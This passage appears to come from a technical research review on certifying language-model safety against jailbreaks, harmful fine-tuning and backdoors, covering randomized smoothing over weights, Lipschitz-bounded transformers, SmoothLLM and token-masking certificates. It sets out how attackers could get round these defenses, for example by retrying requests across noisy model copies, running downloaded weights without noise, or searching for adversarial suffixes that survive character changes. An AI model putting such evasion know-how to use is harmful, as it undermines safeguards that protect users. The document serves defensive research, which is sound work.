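A direct test would start with one open model and several kinds of jailbreak, including personas, many-shot prompts and translated requests. As in the proposed experiment on prompt length, researchers would compute patches that absorb only the attack. They would also fine-tune copies of the model on harmful data by different methods and record each weight change F. For a patch with column b and input a, the cosine with F is

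bᵀFa / (‖a‖ ‖b‖ ‖F‖).

The cosine between a rank-one patch and F can't exceed F's spectral norm divided by its Frobenius norm. If F consists of 100 equally large rank-one pieces, the limit is 0.1, so even a cosine of 0.05 would be half the maximum. Comparing b with Fa, the change that fine-tuning makes to the layer's output for the same token, may be more informative.

A successful jailbreak's patch will almost inevitably point at least slightly in the direction that raises compliance most steeply. Suppose the log-odds of compliance rise by 100 per unit of movement in that direction, and a jailbreak with a patch of length 10 raises them by 6. To a first approximation, the patch moves the model 0.06 in that direction, so its cosine with that direction is only 0.006. A large patch can therefore cause compliance while pointing almost entirely in other directions. The researchers would need to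 compare their results with those for harmless prompts of equal length, failed jailbreaks and fine-tuning on harmless data. The comparison with harmless fine-tuning matters because useful and harmful updates overlap so much.

The strongest evidence would come from removing the part of each jailbreak patch that lies along the harmful fine-tuning directions and checking whether the model refuses again. As a control, researchers would remove a part of the same size along random directions. If only the first removal restored refusals, jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning would share a mechanism that a defender could target. The result might well differ between kinds of jailbreak. Personas would be the most likely to match fine-tuning, given the earlier evidence of a shared persona direction.

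The fragile models of Bakman and colleagues could be used to test, with less compute, the claim that prompts act as training steps. One training step on 32 harmless examples makes these models unsafe. If putting examples in the prompt had the same effect as training on them, a prompt containing those 32 examples should make the models unsafe too.

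## What can be certified over a neighborhood of weights

Testing altered copies of a model can uncover an unsafe one near the deployed weights, but it can't prove that all nearby copies are safe, however many are tested. The single threat model requires such a proof, called a certificate. The two main approaches are to calculate the largest effect a weight change could have as it passes through the layers, and to add random noise to the weights and prove a result about the average over that noise.

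### Following a change through the layers

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), Weng, Zhao and colleagues studied classifiers made only of feed-forward layers. They computed a value ε such that the predicted label cannot change if every weight in a layer moves up or down by at most ε. The largest safe ε may be higher, but no efficient method is known for computing it exactly.

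The main difficulty is ReLU, because its graph bends at zero. If a neuron's input must lie between −1 and 3, Weng and colleagues enclose ReLU between two parallel lines of slope 0.75, one through zero and the other 0.75 above it. Straight lines are easy to carry through later layers, and at the end they give a lower bound on the right label's score and an upper bound on the score of each other label. A search then finds the largest ε at which the lower bound still exceeds every upper bound.

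Each enclosure loses some precision, and it loses more when the input range is wider. If the neuron's input could lie between −2 and 6, the gap between the lines would double to 1.5. A loose bound in one layer therefore widens the ranges in the next, which makes the bounds there looser still. Changing several layers at once loosens the bounds further, because a changed matrix then acts on an input that has also changed.

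Tsai and colleagues give a formula that makes the effect of depth easy to see. If each weight in one layer changes by at most ε, the margin between two labels shifts by at most the product of

- ε,
- the size of that layer's input,
- the largest row sum of each later matrix before the last, and
- the size of the difference between the two labels' weights in the last matrix.

Sizes and row sums here add up absolute values. For example, 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of independent random entries, scaled so that a typical vector keeps about the same length, have row sums of about 25. Ten such matrices after the changed layer contribute a factor of 25¹⁰, or about 100 trillion, to the formula, even though a typical disturbance would reach the output at roughly its original size. The formula has to cover the worst case, in which the contributions of all entries in every layer add up, but in practice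 most of them cancel.

Evans and Tanner give a bound that applies to any architecture. If a network's scores change by at most L for each unit of weight change, a label with margin γ can't flip until the weights have moved at least γ/(√2 L). For the last layer, L is the length of that layer's input, and the bound is exact. With a margin of 2 and an input of length 10, the smallest change that flips the label has length 0.14. For earlier layers, L has to account for every layer that follows, so depth is again a problem. Evans and Tanner estimate L for their trained networks, which gives a useful indication of robustness but not a proof, because the estimate can be too low.

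### Transformers with a built-in limit

Attention is a further obstacle, because in its standard form there is no finite limit on how sharply its output can change with its input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) created a limit by modifying attention and the residual connections and constraining the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They could then calculate a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most Kd. Such a bound also helps with weight changes, because a change to an early layer's weights affects the output by changing the input to later layers.

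Keeping K low made the models much less capable. A model with 2 million parameters and K below 2 correctly predicted the next token of Shakespeare's text 60% of the time. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and K below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, while an ordinary model reached 39.4%. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let K rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

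That figure is an upper bound on what the model could do, and its measured activations were much smaller than the ordinary model's. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A tighter method of calculating K would probably give a smaller number, but the number would have to be far smaller to be useful. Enforcing a bound can also help when the certificate is weak. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers with 45% accuracy, one with a K of 15.2 and the other with a K of 7,618.8. The one with the lower K kept more of its accuracy under attack.

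### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the layers altogether. Researchers developed it for images by adding noise to the pixels, and Chen and colleagues apply it to a language model's weights. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Let p be the resulting average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the weights then move by any change of length r, the new average is at least

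Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The noisy models in the formula form a cloud of points around the deployed weights, and each point in the space is either safe or unsafe. Moving the weights moves the whole cloud but doesn't change which points are safe. For a given p, the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with every unsafe point on the far side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement is worse. The boundary is at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the center of the cloud, which leaves a share p of the cloud on the safe side. After a move of length r toward the boundary, the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, and the share still on the safe side is the bound in the formula.

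This argument requires only a score between 0 and 1, so it works for any architecture and doesn't weaken with depth, but the radius is tiny.

### How far the guarantee reaches

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and report an average safety score of at least 0.9. The formula then gives:

| Length of weight change | Guaranteed average safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.002 | 73% |
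| 0.00384 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

Chen and colleagues list 0.01 as the model's "guaranteed region", but with p = 0.9 almost nothing is guaranteed at that distance.

The noise has a length of about 250, which is about 65,000 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 50%. This gap arises because the noise moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction, as in the earlier comparison of random and worst-case directions, and the certificate has to allow for a possible failure just beyond that.

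Chen and colleagues also measured how far the weights travel in real fine-tuning:

| Training | Distance | Multiple of 0.00384 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 0.071 | 18 |
| General instructions, shorter-distance run | 0.25 | 65 |
| General instructions, longer-distance run | 3.14 | 820 |
| From the base model to the released chat model | 25.98 | 6,800 |
| From the chat model to the developer's later version | 152.06 | 40,000 |

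Even the shortest of these runs moves the weights 18 times as far as the guarantee covers. Chen and colleagues accept that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the guaranteed region, but reply that the guarantee is only a lower bound and that training which doesn't follow the worst directions can safely go much farther. That reply is reasonable for harmless training, but a defender most needs the guarantee against harmful training, which does follow bad directions.

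More testing wouldn't extend the radius much. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples. If every one of them had been safe, they could have claimed a p of about 0.99995 with 99% confidence, and the radius would have risen only to 0.012. Louder noise is the other option. To reach 0.071 with p still at 0.9, σ would have to be about 0.055, but in one of their tables the model's coding score has already fallen to zero at 0.006. (An appendix gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003. Even that would bring the radius only to 0.038, about half the distance of the harmful run.)

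### A guarantee for the noisy model

The formula bounds only the average over noisy copies of the model. The original weights are a single point in the noise distribution, and they could be unsafe even when the average is high. A developer who wants the guarantee therefore has to add noise to the weights before the model answers. But in the direction that Chen and colleagues tabulate, noise at the 0.003 level reduced the coding score from 0.88 to 0.80.

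A single noisy copy may also be less safe than the average. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that limits the difference, but the limit depends on how steeply the original model's score can change with its weights. Scores fall sharply in the worst-case direction, so the limit may be too loose to use.

A developer could draw fresh noise for every request, so that no user is stuck with a bad copy. But this also lets an attacker retry the same request on different copies. If 90% of noisy copies refuse a particular request, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of getting past at least one.

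An attacker who downloads the model and fine-tunes it can avoid the guarantee more simply, by running it without added noise. The formula covers only the fine-tuned weights with noise added. Smoothing could at best protect a service in which the company itself runs the fine-tuned model.

### From weights to prompts

Chen and colleagues link weights to prompts heuristically through the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A model starts by looking up the row for each token it reads, so swapping one token in a prompt for another has the same effect as keeping the prompt and overwriting the old token's row with the new token's. The size of this weight change is the distance between the two rows. For several swaps, the squared distances add, so four swaps of equal size make a weight change twice as large as one swap does.

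Overwriting a token's row changes that token everywhere it appears, including elsewhere in the prompt and in the model's own answer. The equivalence is therefore exact only if the old token appears nowhere else, a condition missing from the theorem.

Few swaps are small enough to qualify. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the total distance has to stay below 0.0038. Each row in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so the two rows could differ by only about 0.00006 in a typical entry. Chen and colleagues plotted the distances between token embeddings and concluded that only a small fraction of swaps have a negligible effect, such as swaps between punctuation marks or between the same word with and without a leading space. This is expected, because a model couldn't tell words apart if most swaps had a negligible effect.

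The theorem doesn't cover added text, because there is no old token whose row could change. Padding the original prompt with thousands of blank tokens and treating the attack as a replacement for them doesn't help, because all the blanks share one row, which can't turn into thousands of different words. The argument therefore doesn't apply to many-shot prompts.

Because the context-to-weights theorem covers added text, one could apply the smoothing formula to implicit weight patches, but the small radius would again be a problem. If the matrix W preserves the length of the relevant vectors, a context that turns a token's vector by about 0.2 degrees corresponds to a patch of norm 0.0038, which reaches the radius by changing just one matrix in one layer.

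A patch depends on the weights, so each noisy copy of the model needs a different patch for the same prompt, but the smoothing formula requires one fixed shift for all copies. If W has 10,000 rows and the context changes the token's vector by as much as the vector's own length, the noise in W alone changes the patch by about 0.3, roughly 80 times the certified radius. The two theorems therefore can't simply be chained, even for a single token. Embedding swaps avoid this problem because the noise has the same distribution in the old token's row as in the new token's row.

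### Certificates stated on text

A defender can also leave the weights alone and certify the prompt. SmoothLLM, a defense from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a vote over the model's responses. Its original guarantee relied on the assumption that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption with two automated attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes.

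In the worked case, a prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character attack suffix, and the defense changes 24 characters in each copy. For one of the attacks on Llama 2, the fitted success rate falls below 5% when six characters of the suffix are changed. At least six of the 24 changes land in the suffix about 98% of the time, so each copy is safe with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. With ten copies, the formula gives a chance above 99.99% that the vote is correct, which exceeds the target of 95%.

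The vote is this reliable only if every suffix fails equally often. Kumarappan and Mehrotra define ε for a single suffix but estimate it from an average over many attack prompts. Suppose one suffix in twenty always survives the changes and the others never do. The average success rate is still 5%, but the robust suffixes defeat the vote every time, however many copies it uses. An attacker would search for those suffixes. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. It is best read as a forecast for attacks like the two Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested. It probably wouldn't hold for long prompts full of examples, because a few typing errors don't change what such prompts mean.

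Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a worst-case guarantee. Their method hides a random selection of the user's tokens, asks the model whether to refuse, and takes a majority vote over many such selections. They fine-tune Llama 3 8B to handle the missing tokens. They report that when the model sees 70% of the tokens, the success rate of one automated attack falls from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the decision withstands changes to 14.6 tokens on average.

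The certified figure doesn't follow from their proof. If the model sees 70% of the tokens, a single changed token is visible in 70% of the selections. A token that makes the model comply whenever it is visible would win the vote by 70 to 30, so the method can't certify even one change. The proof itself correctly requires the winning side's lead to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that a selection misses every changed token. But the theorem states the requirement as 1 − 2ρ, which is much easier to meet. The correct condition gives far smaller radii:

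| Tokens shown | Reported median radius | Most the proof allows | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 tokens | 0 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 15 tokens | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 | 34.2% |

The error doesn't affect the measured fall in attack success, so the defense may still be useful in practice. But any guarantee requires hiding more than half of the user's words, and a guarantee for six tokens cuts the model's general knowledge score by about half. The proof also compares only prompts of equal length, so, like the embedding argument, it doesn't cover added text.

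### Limiting where training can go

A company that sells fine-tuning doesn't need every nearby model to be safe if it can control which ones its customers reach. The simplest way is to cap how far the weights can move from their starting values. Whenever a training step takes them past the limit, the company moves them back to it. This is easy to enforce, but a cap of 0.0038 would leave customers little room to teach the model anything.

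A finer method would bound how much a change in the training data can change the resulting weights. Suppose the company limits the gradient from each example to length c, and a customer swaps one of the 100 examples in a batch for a harmful one. The average gradient for that step changes by at most 2c/100. The next step is harder to bound, because it starts from different weights and the other 99 gradients may also differ. A certificate would have to track this growing uncertainty through every step, so it would be looser for longer training runs, much as the bounds of Weng and colleagues are looser for deeper networks.

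A related problem is defending against backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt at a certified defense. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to pretrained language models that a user fine-tunes to classify text. He and colleagues limit the size of the weights and add noise to the layers nearest the output, both during and after fine-tuning. For each text, a search picks out suspicious passages to randomize, and several noisy copies of the model then vote on the classification. Although He and colleagues smooth the weights, they measure the certified radius in edited tokens, so it bounds the trigger rather than the set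 of weights that poisoned training could produce.

A provider could also get a larger radius by letting customers change fewer weights. Suppose it opens only 7 million of the 7 billion weights to fine-tuning and adds noise just to those. If the model tolerates noise of the same total length as before, σ can be about 32 times as large, and the radius grows from 0.0038 to about 0.12. That is more than the 0.071 that the harmful run moved the weights, although a run limited to fewer weights might have to move them farther. The model might also perform badly with so much noise in so few weights, so this would need testing.

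### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that even a correct certificate can mislead. For an image classifier, it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but it doesn't establish that the current label is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label with 75% confidence. Smoothing would certify all its answers, although the classifier is useless. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns which regions aren't worth searching.

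Some of this matters less for weights, because a developer knows which file it is certifying and can test that file before anyone attacks it. But a model that refuses everything is much like the useless classifier, and it would be safe throughout a very large neighborhood. A certified radius therefore means little without ability scores for the same noisy model.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that a certificate in one norm may offer little protection in another. If all 7 billion weights move by the same amount, the certified radius of 0.0038 allows each to move by only about 0.00000005. Converting weights of around 0.02 from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 moves a model of this size by a total of about 3, nearly 800 times the radius, because of rounding. Developers routinely make such conversions and don't expect refusals to disappear, which suggests that the certificate covers only a small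 part of the region that is safe in practice.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the word "guarantee" encourages people to trust a system too much and neglect other defenses, in answer to the view that a small guarantee is still better than none. They add that even if certificates are still research tools for experts who understand the limits, the people who eventually rely on them may not be experts.

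How useful a certificate is depends on whether anything keeps the attacker within the bound. A company that runs its customers' fine-tuned models can cap how far the weights move and add the noise itself, so customers can't violate the proof's conditions. Even a modest certificate would then be worth having, provided the cap left enough room for useful training. Nobody can impose a similar cap on a person who writes prompts without restricting what that person may type.
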